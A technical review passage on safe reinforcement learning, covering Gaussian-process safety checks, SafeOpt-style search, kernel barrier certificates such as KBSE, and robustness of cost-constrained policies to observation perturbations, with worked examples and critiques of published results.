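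Gaussian processes that model the policy itself seem to be rare. Goodall and Belardinelli's review of related work lists processes for dynamics, rewards and safety costs, but none for the policy. The closest equivalent is the radial-basis controller often used with PILCO, a model-based method that learns control tasks from very few trials. A plain sum of bumps with weights w is exactly the mean of a Gaussian process with made-up observations y = (K + vI)w at the bumps' centres, though the equality is no longer exact if the bumps are divided by their sum, as in normalised networks. For example, the corridor policy described earlier is the mean of a process fitted to noise-free speeds of 1.27, 2.00 and −0.73 at 1, 2 and 3 metres. Such a controller uses only the mean, so it has no measure of where its actions are uncertain.

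### Checking a policy before it runs

Polymenakos and colleagues add a safety check to PILCO. One Gaussian process for each state variable predicts how that variable will change, given the current state and action. To predict a whole episode, the method feeds each prediction into the next. A Gaussian passed through a nonlinear model is no longer Gaussian, so PILCO uses moment matching, which approximates the result with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance.

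If qₜ is the predicted probability of being safe at step t, the predicted probability of a safe episode is

Q = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_T.

If each of fifty steps is safe with probability 0.998, multiplying the probabilities gives a 0.905 chance that all fifty are safe. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent, so it underestimates safety when danger at one step usually comes with danger at the next.

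The learner maximises R + ξQ, where R is the predicted reward and ξ is a weight. If the resulting policy's Q is below a threshold, such as 0.9, the learner raises ξ and optimises again without running the policy. If Q is well above the threshold, the learner runs the policy and lowers ξ. The weight therefore acts like a Lagrange multiplier that responds to predicted violations rather than actual ones.

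The method guarantees only that each policy is safe according to the current model. It has no theorem that relates predicted safety to real safety. The check also cannot cover the first data, because the learner needs that data to build the model. In a test with a swimming robot, training began with ten episodes of random actions, and the reported violations exclude those episodes.

In a simulated junction where two cars could collide, the method had 30 collisions in 526 trials (5.7%), within the permitted 10%. With fixed penalty weights of 1, 10 and 20, the collision rates were 85%, 4.4% and 11%. The weight of 10 was therefore slightly safer than the method, but it performed worse on the driving task. The check removes the need to find that weight by trial and error, which would cause collisions.

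The result was clearer in a heating task, where the controller had to warm one room without overheating the room next door. Plain PILCO broke the temperature limit in an average of 4.5 out of five 12-hour episodes, while the safe version never did and had almost the same temperature error. In the harder swimmer task, the swimmer broke its joint limits in an average of one episode out of at most ten, so its violation rate was at or above the permitted 10%.

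### Checking each action

Goodall and Belardinelli apply a similar check to single actions. Their method needs a simple backup controller and an invariant set, a region that the system never leaves while the backup is in control. Before each action, the Gaussian process predicts what would happen if the agent took that action and then handed control to the backup for N steps. The prediction is a series of ellipsoids that should contain the state. If all the ellipsoids lie in the safe region and the last lies in the invariant set, the agent may take the action. Otherwise the backup takes over.

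The agent can be any neural network, because safety depends only on the backup and the model. If the agent starts in the invariant set and each check fails with probability at most εₜ, the chance of ever leaving the safe region is at most the sum of the εₜ. With εₜ = 0.0001 and 1,000 steps, the agent stays in the safe region with probability at least 0.9.

A second theorem connects the checks to the learned model. It assumes that the dynamics are smooth, that the model's confidence bounds are correct with probability 1 − δ, and that the predicted distributions are close to Gaussian. The last assumption fails, for example, when a small disturbance determines whether a robot falls left or right, because the best-fitting Gaussian is centred between the two outcomes, where the robot is unlikely to be.

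The failure probability is also less strict than it looks. The paper sets the size of the ellipsoids from a one-dimensional Gaussian, so εₜ limits the predicted chance of crossing one flat boundary at one step. A check covers several boundaries and up to N steps, and those chances add up. (Anyone implementing this method or safe PILCO should also note that both papers leave the inverse out of the variance formula.)

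The shield had a measured safety probability of 1.000 at the end of training in all ten test tasks, with five runs per task. CPO managed this in only two. Some of the returns and safety probabilities were:

| Task | Shield | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a moving cart | 30.7, 1.000 | 152, 0.980 | 171, 0.811 |
| Mountain car | 91.3, 1.000 | −30.4, 0.995 | 73.2, 0.884 |
| Second obstacle course | 22.9, 1.000 | 15.3, 0.939 | 34.2, 0.000 |
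| Hopping robot | 1,000, 1.000 | 1,005, 0.976 | 624, 0.000 |

The comparison favours the shield, as Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge, because the other two methods have no backup controller. Those methods also aim to limit expected cost rather than prevent every violation. The shield's performance can depend heavily on the backup. With the hopping robot, the shield intervened at every step, so the robot earned the full reward for staying upright, but the learned policy never had control. The researchers had designed that backup from a linear approximation of the simulator's own dynamics, which a learner in an unknown environment would not know.

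The results in the table also come from the end of training. The shield allowed some violations early on, when the model was still inaccurate. Its guarantee holds only once the model is well calibrated, so it does not cover the riskiest part of training.

### Searching safely through policy settings

SafeOpt is a method for tuning the settings of a policy without a model of the dynamics. Berkenkamp extends it to several safety constraints. It starts with at least one setting that is known to be safe and assumes that the cost cannot change faster than a known rate L. If u(θ) is the upper bound at a safe setting θ, another setting at distance r from it is safe when

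u(θ) + L·r ≤ d.

The upper bound on the warehouse robot's cost at 2 m/s is 0.69. If the cost can rise by at most 1 for each extra m/s, every speed up to 2.31 m/s is safe.

At each round, SafeOpt chooses among safe settings that might have the highest reward and safe settings whose results might show that others are safe too. It tries the one whose reward or cost is most uncertain. This expands the safe region without wasting trials on settings that are safe but clearly poor.

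With probability at least 1 − δ, every setting it tries is safe, and it eventually comes within a chosen error of the best setting it can reach, which may not be the best overall. If the robot's cost is over the limit between 2.5 and 4 m/s but low again at 5 m/s, the search will normally never get to 5 m/s. A setting counts as safe if the true cost behind the noisy measurements is within the limit, so a single episode may still exceed it. The proof also requires a finite set of settings, a correct norm bound B and noise without heavy tails.

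The bound on the number of trials is too loose to be useful for planning. With 100 reachable settings, a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and a permitted error of 0.1, the bound exceeds 17,000 trials. In Berkenkamp's one-dimensional illustration, the method finds the best safe setting after ten trials. He also used the method to tune controllers on a real flying robot.

A Gaussian process can take conditions such as battery level as extra inputs, so that what the robot learns at one level carries over to similar levels. The safety guarantee then assumes that every condition that arises has at least one setting already known to be safe. An adversary who could choose the conditions could easily violate this assumption.

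SafeOpt works best with a few settings, but a neural network has thousands of parameters. Provably Lifetime Safe RL (PLS), introduced in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025), reduces the search to two numbers, a target reward and a target cost. PLS first trains a neural network called a constrained decision transformer on recorded episodes to choose actions that fit both targets. Because this network often misses its targets, PLS uses Gaussian processes to model the real reward and cost as functions of the two targets, and searches for the best targets much as SafeOpt does.

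PLS needs a pair of targets known to be safe, which is usually easy to find by asking for little reward and little cost. It then keeps the expected cost of every policy it tries within the limit, with probability at least 1 − Δ. For 100 candidate pairs and Δ = 0.05, the bound uses about four standard deviations at the first trial and five at the tenth. (The paper's rule for finding targets that could expand the safe set has a minus sign where the logic requires a plus.)

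A separate theorem justifies the use of Gaussian processes. If the environment is nearly deterministic and the recorded data cover the targets well, the gap between targets and results is approximately a smooth Gaussian process multiplied by H²/√n, where n is the number of recorded episodes and H is the number of steps in each. With 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, that factor is about 32,000, far above the maximum possible return of 1,000. The theorem therefore supports the assumption that the gap is smooth, but does not show that the gap is small.

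The experiments also test the same kind of network with fixed targets, which isolates the effect of the search. The table shows normalised reward, followed by cost as a fraction of the limit.

| Task | Fixed targets | PLS |
|---|---|---|
| Ant-Circle | 0.47, 2.23 | 0.41, 0.77 |
| Drone-Circle | 0.60, 1.12 | 0.59, 0.90 |
| Ant-Run | 0.72, 0.90 | 0.78, 0.77 |
| Hopper-Velocity | 0.68, 0.12 | 0.83, 0.42 |

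The search lowered the cost where the fixed targets broke the limit, and used more of the permitted cost where they were too cautious. Of the seven methods, only PLS kept its average cost within the limit in all nine tasks. Wachi and colleagues describe the process as safe from learning to operation, but the guarantee does not cover the collection of the recorded episodes. They acknowledge that the best targets for a given network may still produce a poor policy, and that a few unsafe trials can occur when the Gaussian process is inaccurate.

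### When the kernel or the noise is wrong

All these guarantees depend on the kernel. If the warehouse robot's kernel had a width of 2 m/s instead of 1, the upper bound at 2.5 m/s would fall from 1.28 to 0.94, and that speed would pass the test. The two observations give little reason to prefer either width. Learners often fit the width to their data, but the theorems assume it is fixed in advance. Fitting is risky here because a cautious learner collects most of its data where costs are low. If costs are flat there but rise steeply beyond, fitting will produce a wide kernel and make the learner overconfident just before the rise.

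Outliers cause a different problem. The variance formula contains the observed points but not the observed values, so a surprising measurement does not make a Gaussian process less certain. Hickman, Lu and Prince (2025), in *Hybrid Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace it with a Student-t process, which is based on a distribution with heavier tails. For the same kernel, the mean is unchanged, but the variance is multiplied by

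(ν + yᵀ(K + vI)⁻¹y − 2)/(ν + n − 2),

where ν controls how heavy the tails are. They use ν = 3.

Suppose the robot's measured cost at 2 m/s had been 5 instead of 0.5. At 1.5 m/s, the Gaussian process's standard deviation would stay at 0.19, while the Student-t process's would rise from 0.12 to 0.68. The correction can also reduce caution, since the Student-t process is more confident than the Gaussian one with the original, unsurprising data. It does not discount the outlier, contrary to what Hickman and colleagues suggest. The predicted cost rises from 0.38 to 2.84 in both models, unless fitting gives them different kernels.

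One study compared a Student-t process with a Gaussian process in a grid world where an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding unsafe squares. The training data contained artificial outliers, and some of the unsafe squares moved before deployment. Averaged over 45 experiments per model, the total cost was 35.1 with the Student-t process and 58.5 with the Gaussian process. The agent reached its goal in 92% of episodes with the Student-t process and 86% with the Gaussian process.

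It is hard to tell how much of this improvement comes from handling outliers. The researchers created the outliers by multiplying both the position and the measured value by factors such as 60, which puts most of them far outside the grid. With a Gaussian kernel, such distant points barely affect predictions inside the grid except by distorting the fitted kernel. The algorithm's fallback is also weak, because if no action passes the safety test, the agent takes the one with the highest predicted reward, which may be unsafe. The method has no safety guarantee with either model.

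### When an adversary can shift the chosen setting

A confidence bound protects against ignorance of the function, but not against someone changing the input after the learner has chosen it. Bogunovic, Jegelka and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, study that problem. Their algorithm, StableOpt, looks for the input x that maximises

min f(x + e) over all shifts e of size at most ε.

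Choosing the input with the highest worst-case value favours broad peaks over narrow ones. One test function has a maximum of 20.8, but shifting the input by up to 0.5 from that point can reduce the value to −22.3. The most robust input has a worst-case value of −4.3 under the same shifts.

In each round, StableOpt picks the input whose upper bound is highest under the worst-case shift. It then finds the shift of that input with the lowest lower bound and measures the function at the shifted point. After enough rounds, it returns an input whose worst-case value is, with high probability, within a chosen error of the best possible. For the Gaussian kernel, no algorithm can achieve this with far fewer measurements. The guarantee again assumes a known kernel, a bound on the function's norm and Gaussian noise.

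In 100 repetitions on the test function, StableOpt clearly outperformed four simpler methods, some of which ended up near the fragile peak. A variant handles parameters that the learner can control during the search but not afterwards. In one test of this variant, a robot had to choose a push that would work for either of two target positions.

The same idea can make the safety test robust. If the warehouse robot's real speed may differ from its setting by up to 0.5 m/s, the upper bound must stay within the limit across that range. A setting of 2 m/s then fails because the bound at 2.5 m/s is 1.28, but 1.75 m/s passes because the highest bound in its range is 0.93.

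StableOpt has no cost limit, and its search would be dangerous on a real robot because it deliberately measures the points that could turn out worst. It also protects only a single choice, such as a policy's settings, against a single small shift. This does not protect the policy against an adversary who tampers with its observations, because the policy acts hundreds of times per episode and the adversary can choose a new shift at every step, depending on where the earlier ones have led the robot.

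## Can a kernel method bound the chance of reaching an unsafe state?

The Gaussian process shield has to predict several steps ahead before every action. A barrier function avoids this. It assigns each state a number that measures danger, and a condition on how that number changes in one step is enough to bound the chance of reaching an unsafe state during an episode. KBSE, the method in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani, 2026), learns a barrier function from data while training a neural network policy. It gives a safety probability for the finished policy, which CPO and the Lagrangian methods do not.

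### Barrier functions

A barrier function B is never negative, and it satisfies three conditions for some constants η, ν and c, where ν > η and c ≥ 0:

B(s₀) ≤ η at the starting state,

B(s) ≥ ν at every unsafe state,

E[B(s′) | s] − B(s) ≤ c at every state, where s′ is the next state.

Harold Kushner proved in 1967 that the probability of reaching an unsafe state within T steps is then at most

(η + cT)/ν.

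The bound is older than the term "barrier certificate". According to *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026), researchers first introduced barrier certificates for deterministic systems and later extended them to random ones.

The reasoning is the same as for a gambler who starts with £5, cannot borrow and plays only fair games. The gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever holding £100, because a higher chance would make the average winnings positive. The barrier value corresponds to the gambler's money, and c allows each game to be slightly favourable. With η = 0.05, ν = 1 and c = 0.0005, the chance of reaching an unsafe state is at most 10% over 100 steps and 55% over 1,000. Over 2,000 steps the bound exceeds 100%, so it gives no information.

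Suppose a robot starts ten squares from a ledge. At each step it moves one square towards the ledge with probability 0.4 and one square away with probability 0.6, and the episode ends if it falls off. Let B = (2/3)ˣ, where x is the distance to the ledge. The expected next value is

0.4 × (2/3)ˣ⁻¹ + 0.6 × (2/3)ˣ⁺¹ = (2/3)ˣ,

so c = 0. B is 1 at the ledge and 0.017 at the start, so the robot has at most a 1.7% chance of ever falling, however long the episode lasts.

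Small errors in the probabilities can make such a bound useless. If the robot actually moves towards the ledge with probability 0.42, B rises by up to 0.011 per step, and the bound over 100 steps becomes 1.13, while the true chance of ever falling is only about 4%. The bound is loose because it assumes the worst rise at every step, although that rise occurs only next to the ledge, where the robot rarely goes. A different barrier function would give a good bound, but finding it requires knowing the new probabilities.

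### Estimating the next value from data

The third condition involves an average over the next state, but the transition probabilities are unknown. So KBSE estimates this average with a conditional mean embedding, which represents a probability distribution as a single function in an RKHS.

The embedding of a distribution is the average of the kernel bumps centred on its possible outcomes. The value of B at a point is its inner product with the bump there, so the average value of B is its inner product with the average bump. A conditional mean embedding μ(s,a) does this for the next state, given the present state and action:

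E[B(s′) | s, a] = ⟨B, μ(s,a)⟩.

With N recorded transitions (sᵢ, aᵢ, sᵢ′), the estimate is a weighted sum over the data:

E[B(s′) | s, a] ≈ Σᵢ wᵢ(s,a) B(sᵢ′), with w(s,a) = (K + vI)⁻¹k(s,a).

K, k and v have the same roles as in a Gaussian process, with state-action pairs as the points, so these are the weights a Gaussian process would use to predict B(s′). Transitions that began in a similar state with a similar action get more weight.

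For example, suppose a robot has tried speeds of 1 and 2 m/s from the same position, and B was 0.1 and 0.3 at the places where it ended up. With the kernel and the value of v used for the warehouse robot, a speed of 1.5 m/s gives each outcome a weight of 0.546, so the expected next value of B is 0.546 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.22. The weights add up to 1.09, so they are not exactly probabilities, and in other cases some can be negative.

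This method is convenient because the learner never has to model the distribution of the next state. Once it has the weights, it can estimate the average of any function in the RKHS, including a new B.

### Allowing for estimation error

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between two distributions is the RKHS distance between their embeddings. It equals the most that the average of a function with RKHS norm at most 1 can differ between the two distributions. If the MMD is at most ε, the averages of B therefore differ by at most ε‖B‖.

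KBSE uses this fact to allow for error in the estimate. It considers the ambiguity set, which contains every embedding within ε of the estimated one, and requires the third condition to hold for all of them. With a Gaussian kernel, this amounts to adding a margin:

Σᵢ wᵢ(s,a) B(sᵢ′) + ε‖B‖ − B(s) ≤ c.

Romao, Hota and Abate (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimal and Safe Control of Stochastic Systems*, had already used the same margin without a barrier function. They work backwards from the end of the episode and calculate, for each state, the highest safety probability that any action can guarantee under the worst embedding in the set. They proved that the best policy needs no randomness and no memory of earlier states. In their test, a controller had to keep a room between 19 and 22°C for 90 minutes. They used 7,000 recorded transitions and a grid of 35 temperatures, and the guaranteed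 probability fell as ε grew. A grid of 35 points is enough for one temperature, but a grid over a robot's 27 state variables would be far too large to compute with. *Distributionally Robust Control Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Safety and Reach-Avoid Specifications* (2025) uses barrier functions to avoid this problem.

For the size of the set, Majumdar and colleagues use the formula

ε = √(C/N) · (1 + √(2 ln(1/ζ))),

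where C is the largest value of κ(s,s), which is 1 for a Gaussian kernel, and 1 − ζ is the confidence. With 1,000 samples and 95% confidence,

ε = 0.0316 × (1 + 2.448) = 0.109.

This radius is large because the margin applies at every step. In *Kernel-Based Learning of Safety Barriers*, Schön, Zhong and Soudjani (2026) show how loose the guarantee can be. For a simple two-dimensional system, they found a barrier function with η = 0.263, ν = 1 and c = 0.047. This guarantees a safety probability of about 50% over five steps, while simulations from one starting point put the true figure at 85–88%. They set ε to 0.001 with 1,000 samples, but the formula would require about 12 million samples for a radius that small at 95% confidence.

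The second test simulated a car with a neural network controller overtaking another car, again over five steps. The certified safety was 53.7% with no allowance for error and 5.07% with ε = 0.021.

The formula may also be too optimistic for this purpose. It comes from *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Distributionally Robust Nonlinear Chance-Constrained Optimization with Finite-Sample Guarantee* (Nemmour, Kremer and colleagues, 2022), and Schön and colleagues point out that this paper concerns ordinary embeddings rather than conditional ones. An ordinary embedding uses all N samples to estimate one distribution, while a conditional embedding has to estimate a different distribution for every state and action, often from only a few nearby samples. Schön and colleagues therefore assume that a valid ε is known. They also call independent data a strong assumption. KBSE draws its data at random from storage,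 but the data are still dependent because they come from successive steps of the same episodes.

### Learning the barrier and correcting actions

KBSE labels each recorded state as safe or unsafe and fits B, a weighted sum of Gaussian bumps, to the labels by regression. It then sets η to B(s₀) and ν to the lowest value of B among the unsafe states, and uses the estimated embedding to find c. Kushner's bound requires B to stay above zero, but the fit does not enforce this. The algorithm refits B on 500 to 2,000 samples, after every 10,000 training steps in most tasks.

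When the agent is in an unsafe state, KBSE corrects its action. It fits a linear model, s′ ≈ Ps + Qa, to the last 500 transitions and looks for the action ā closest to the policy's choice a such that

B(Ps + Qā) ≤ ν.

Suppose positions beyond 1 metre are unsafe, B reaches ν at exactly that point, and the model predicts s′ = s + 0.5a. With the robot at 1.1 metres, the policy outputs a = 0.4, which would move it to 1.3 metres. KBSE replaces this with −0.2, the nearest action that returns the robot to 1 metre. If the motors allow nothing below −0.1, no allowed action reaches 1 metre, so the problem has no solution and the robot remains in the unsafe region.

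Majumdar and colleagues attribute violations during training to cases like this, in which no safe action exists. But the published algorithm checks whether the current state is unsafe, so it intervenes only after the agent has entered the unsafe region. It can shorten a violation but not prevent one. The Gaussian process shield checks an action before the agent leaves the safe region.

### The formula for c

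The constant c matters more than η in long episodes, because Kushner's bound multiplies it by T. Theorem 2 of the KBSE paper requires that in every state at least one action keeps the expected rise in B, including the margin, below c. The smallest valid c therefore comes from taking the best action in each state and then the worst state:

c = max over s of min over a.

Equation 13, which the paper gives for calculating c, has the opposite order: a minimum over states of a maximum over actions. The appendix proves Theorem 2 but does not derive or correct the equation. The two can give very different answers. Suppose the expected rises in B, including the margin, are:

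| State | Brake | Accelerate |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the ledge | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Near the ledge | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Theorem 2 gives c = 0.05, the rise when the robot brakes near the ledge. Equation 13 gives c = 0.01, the rise when it accelerates far away, but no action near the ledge can keep the rise that low. With η = 0.05, ν = 1 and T = 10, the bound on the chance of falling is 55% for c = 0.05 and 15% for c = 0.01. Schön and colleagues state the condition in the correct order.

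The equation could be a misprint, but the published safety probabilities suggest otherwise. At the state where B is lowest, the true expected next value cannot be lower than B, so c must be at least about ε‖B‖ unless the estimate is badly wrong. The norm of B is at least ν, because no function in this RKHS can exceed its norm at any point. Kushner's bound is therefore at least about εT. In most of the experiments, N was 2,000, ε was 0.093 and episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps, which gives a bound of 93. A bound on a probability is useless once it reaches 1, yet the paper reports guaranteed safety of up to 97.2%. Those figures are hard to explain if the calculation used the correct order, and they should not count as guarantees.

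Even that ε is about 28% too small, because the paper uses a base-10 logarithm instead of the natural logarithm. This lowers the confidence level in the formula from the 99.999% intended for the experiments to 99.3%.

Kushner's bound may also not apply to the trained policy. Theorem 2 shows that a suitable action exists in each state, so the bound applies to a controller that takes those actions, but the neural network may take others. Majumdar and colleagues argue that policies trained on corrected actions will gradually come to satisfy the conditions, but they do not prove it. They also acknowledge in the appendix that KBSE may not find the best policy, although the abstract describes it as learning an optimal one.

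### Results on simulated robots

The researchers tested KBSE on seven control tasks with 2 to 376 state variables. They compared it with four Lagrangian methods, which combine ordinary or PID multipliers with either deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) or soft actor-critic (SAC). Both algorithms are off-policy, meaning they can learn from data that earlier policies collected. The table shows the final average reward and cost for KBSE and for whichever baseline earned the most reward.

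| Task (state variables) | Stated safety | Training violations | KBSE: reward, cost | Best-earning baseline: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (3) | 0.643 | 4,211 | −165, 7.8 | −120, 4.2 |
| Mountain car (2) | 0.572 | 342 | 93.0, 18.2 | 94.0, 12.8 |
| Inverted pendulum (4) | 0.972 | 24 | 1,000, 0 | 1,000, 0 |
| Hopper (11) | 0.958 | 5,250 | 3,204, 0 | 2,992, 0 |
| Walker (17) | 0.915 | 7,289 | 3,820, 0 | 2,042, 21.2 |
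| Ant (27) | 0.729 | 105,113 | 5,820, 0 | 1,404, 50.0 |
| Humanoid (376) | 0.872 | 923 | 5,483, 0 | 5,470, 0 |

KBSE earned far more reward than the baselines on SafetyWalker and SafetyAnt, with no safety cost in testing. On the hopper it earned 7% more than the best baseline. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that it has more room to improve in high-dimensional tasks, but on the humanoid, which has by far the most state variables, it only matched one of the baselines.

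KBSE did worse on two of the small tasks. On SafetyMountainCar, where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill without reversing too far, KBSE had a higher cost than all four baselines, two of which had no cost because they never reached the goal. On the pendulum, KBSE had the second-highest cost and the lowest reward of the five methods, so the abstract's claim of safety "without degradation in reward accumulation" does not hold there.

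Training was far from safe. In SafetyAnt, a four-legged robot has to keep its centre of mass above 0.25 metres, but it can run faster by bending its legs and dropping lower. The robot violated this limit 105,113 times in 600,000 steps, or about one step in six, and training took more than twice as long as for the baselines. The researchers report that violations become much rarer later in training. This is true of the inverted pendulum, where 90% of violations occurred in the first 7% of training, but much less so of the pendulum and the mountain car, where it took about 82% of training to reach the same share. At a constant violation rate, it would have taken 90%.

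The researchers do not report training violations for the baselines because, they say, the baselines' problem formulation does not permit a set amount of violation. They could still have counted the baselines' unsafe steps, and without that count the experiments cannot show whether KBSE makes exploration safer. They also did not compare KBSE with CPO or other on-policy methods, which they describe as slow to converge and prone to high variance.

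Every average cost and average episode length in the final tests is a multiple of 0.2, which suggests that each average covers only five episodes. The stated bound for SafetyAnt allows a policy to enter the unsafe region in 27% of episodes, and such a policy would have about a 21% chance of completing five episodes without a violation. The paper also does not report the share of test episodes with a violation, which is needed to check the stated probabilities.

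### Could a cost limit express the same constraint?

Another reason CPO and similar methods do not apply to their problem, according to Majumdar and colleagues, is that no additive cost can express a limit on the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. This claim about additive costs is true only if the cost depends only on the original state and action.

The difficulty goes away if the state includes a flag that starts at 0 and changes permanently to 1 when the agent first enters the unsafe region. The cost is 1 at the step when the flag changes and 0 at every other step. An episode's total cost is then 1 if the agent was ever unsafe and 0 otherwise, so the expected total cost equals the probability that the agent enters the unsafe region during the episode. Setting the limit to d = δ gives the constraint that KBSE is meant to enforce.

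The earlier policy enters the unsafe region in 2% of episodes and stays there for 50 steps. Assigning a cost only on first entry lowers its expected cost from 1 to 0.02. The cost must be undiscounted, because discounting would give late entries too little weight.

Romao and colleagues get a similar effect without a flag, because their calculation sets the safety probability to zero as soon as the state leaves the safe set, and nothing afterwards can restore it. Reinforcement learning needs the flag because the agent may continue to collect reward after a violation.

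CPO or a Lagrangian method could therefore work on this problem, although the cost would be hard to learn from because it would occur at most once per episode. These methods would estimate the probability from sampled episodes, whereas a valid barrier function would give an upper bound. In both formulations, once an episode has become unsafe, the constraint gives the agent no reason to leave the unsafe region.

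### Estimation error and attacks

The ambiguity set protects against having too little data from the training environment. Its radius ε shrinks as 1/√N and would reach zero with unlimited data. If the environment changes after training, its transition probabilities may fall outside the set. Schön and colleagues suggest enlarging ε to cover such changes, but in their overtaking test even a modest radius removed almost all of the certified safety.

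An attack on the robot's sensors can cause harm without changing any transition probability. Suppose the robot also has a fast action that moves it towards the ledge with probability 0.6, and that it uses this action only when it is far from the ledge. If an attacker makes its sensor always show a large distance, the robot will take the fast action at every step and is certain to fall off eventually. This would happen even if the estimated embeddings were exact for every state and action, because the robot would be choosing actions for a state it was not in.

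## Does a policy that meets its cost limit still meet it when its observations are disturbed?

A policy that meets its cost limit often exceeds it when its observations are disturbed. In one simulated task, a car that almost never broke its speed limit or left its lane had an average cost of 0.16 per episode. When every number it observed could be wrong by up to 0.05, its cost rose to about 184 in a 200-step episode. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) reports this result, explains why policies trained under a cost limit are vulnerable to such errors, and proposes a way to train safer ones. Later tests of that training method have had mixed results.

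### The observation adversary

An observation adversary is a rule ν that replaces the true state s with a false one, ν(s), before the policy receives it. The agent then draws its action from π(a|ν(s)), while the environment transitions from the true state. The transition probabilities, rewards and costs are the same as in training. The false state must lie within a distance ε of the true one, and in the experiments ε is the largest error allowed in any coordinate.

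An adversary can also model sensor errors that no one causes deliberately. A designer who does not know what form these errors will take can use the worst case within ε to represent them all.

Let π∘ν be the policy that results when π acts on the false observations. Liu and colleagues study two adversaries. Within the range ε, the maximum-cost perturbation makes J_C(π∘ν) as large as possible, and the maximum-reward perturbation does the same for J(π∘ν). In several tasks, the maximum-reward perturbation raised the cost more than the maximum-cost perturbation did, even though high reward is what the agent trains for.

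### Why more reward can mean more cost

Liu and colleagues call a policy tempting if it earns more reward than the best feasible policy. Every tempting policy breaks the cost limit, because no feasible policy earns more than the best one. In the two-action problem, where the limit is 0.25, the best feasible policy takes the risky action with probability 0.25 and earns 0.55. The tempting policies are those that take the risky action more often.

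Suppose an adversary can add 0.1 to the chance of the risky action. The agent then takes that action with probability 0.35, so its cost is 0.35 and its reward rises to 0.61. An operator who monitors only the reward would see an improvement. In general, if a disturbance raises the reward of the best feasible policy, the disturbed policy is tempting: it earns more than any policy within the cost limit, so it must exceed that limit.

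An adversary that lowers the reward can also lower the cost. If it subtracts 0.1 from the chance of the risky action, the reward falls to 0.49 and the cost to 0.15. Liu and colleagues tested reward-minimising disturbances on ordinary policies in four tasks, and the average cost never exceeded 1.2. Defences that protect only the reward therefore address a different threat from disturbances that raise the cost.

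The best feasible policy is also vulnerable to disturbances because it uses the whole cost limit, leaving no room for added cost. A policy with slack could earn more reward, for example by switching to a tempting policy in a few episodes, so it would not be the best.

A robust policy must keep its cost far enough below the limit that an attack cannot push it over. If the adversary can add 0.1 to the cost, the agent must take the risky action with probability at most 0.15, and it earns 0.49 instead of 0.55 when its observations are accurate. The loss of 0.06 is the margin of 0.1 multiplied by the Lagrange multiplier of 0.6. Under attack, the cost rises to the limit of 0.25 and the reward returns to 0.55.

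### What a smooth policy guarantees

A false observation changes the agent's action probabilities, just as a policy update does, so the theory behind CPO applies. Suppose the policy is Lipschitz with constant L, meaning that an observation error of size x changes the action probabilities by at most Lx in total variation. The disturbed policy then stays within Lε of the original in every state. Liu and colleagues put this into CPO's upper bound on cost and obtain, for any feasible policy,

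J_C(π∘ν) ≤ d + 2LεC · (1/(1−γ) + 4γLε/(1−γ)²) · (p + γ/(1−γ)),

where C is the largest cost of a single step and p is the highest probability, over all states and actions, of entering an unsafe state at the next step.

With L = 1, ε = 0.05, γ = 0.99 and C = 1, the first factor is 0.1, the second is 100 + 1,980 = 2,080, and the third lies between 99 and 100. The allowance above the limit is therefore at least 20,500, although no policy can have a discounted cost above 100. The bound says nothing at these settings. The product Lε would have to be about 0.0025, a twentieth of its value here, before the allowance fell to 100. (The proof supports a 2 where the theorem has a 4, but this only halves the allowance.)

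Assuming that L is 1 is also optimistic. If a policy adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its mean action, and the mean changes by as much as the observation does, L is about 4.

A better proof could not make the bound useful. Suppose a robot is on a narrow ridge, where one wrong action at any step sends it into an unsafe region permanently. It never takes that action when its observations are correct, but false observations make it do so with probability 0.05 per step. Its expected discounted cost rises from 0 to 84 out of a possible 100. Any bound that uses only L, ε and γ has to cover this case. Most tasks are more forgiving, but a useful bound would have to account for how they differ from this one.

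Liu and colleagues see the term p as a reason to keep a safe distance from unsafe states. The advice is sensible, but the formula gives it little support, because lowering p from 1 to 0 reduces the allowance by only 1%.

### Training with disturbed observations

The alternative to a bound is to disturb the observations during training. The aim is to

maximise J(π∘ν) subject to J_C(π∘ν) ≤ d, for every allowed ν.

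Liu and colleagues use PPO with a PID Lagrange multiplier, λ. In each round, the agent acts on disturbed observations while the learner records the actual rewards and costs. The learner uses these to update λ and the policy as usual. It also updates its estimates of the action-value functions for reward and cost, which determine the next round's disturbances. The disturbances start small and grow, because full-strength disturbances at the start could stop the agent from exploring.

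In the two-action problem, such a learner would measure a cost of p + 0.1 instead of p. The multiplier would rise whenever p + 0.1 exceeded 0.25, pushing p down towards 0.15, so the learner would find the right margin without a formula for it.

The researchers trained simulated cars, drones and four-legged ants. The Run tasks reward speed but have a speed limit and two side boundaries. The Circle tasks reward running round a circle that is wider than the safe region. The cost limit was 5 in every task, and ε was 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the other robots. Each value below averages five training runs with 50 test episodes each. The policies in the last two columns were trained under the maximum-cost perturbation. In each pair of attacked costs, the first is from the maximum-cost attack and the second is from the maximum-reward attack.

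| Task | Ordinary policy: reward, cost | Ordinary policy: attacked costs | Trained policy: reward | Trained policy: attacked costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561, 0.2 | 184, 184 | 506 | 0.0, 0.0 |
| Drone-Run | 346, 0.0 | 79, 79 | 263 | 3.0, 13.5 |
| Ant-Run | 703, 1.3 | 66, 121 | 615 | 2.2, 5.3 |
| Car-Circle | 447, 1.3 | 39, 89 | 270 | 1.4, 9.0 |
| Drone-Circle | 707, 4.6 | 24, 20 | 310 | 0.9, 11.2 |
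| Ant-Circle | 187, 4.5 | 67, 81 | 122 | 1.9, 9.0 |

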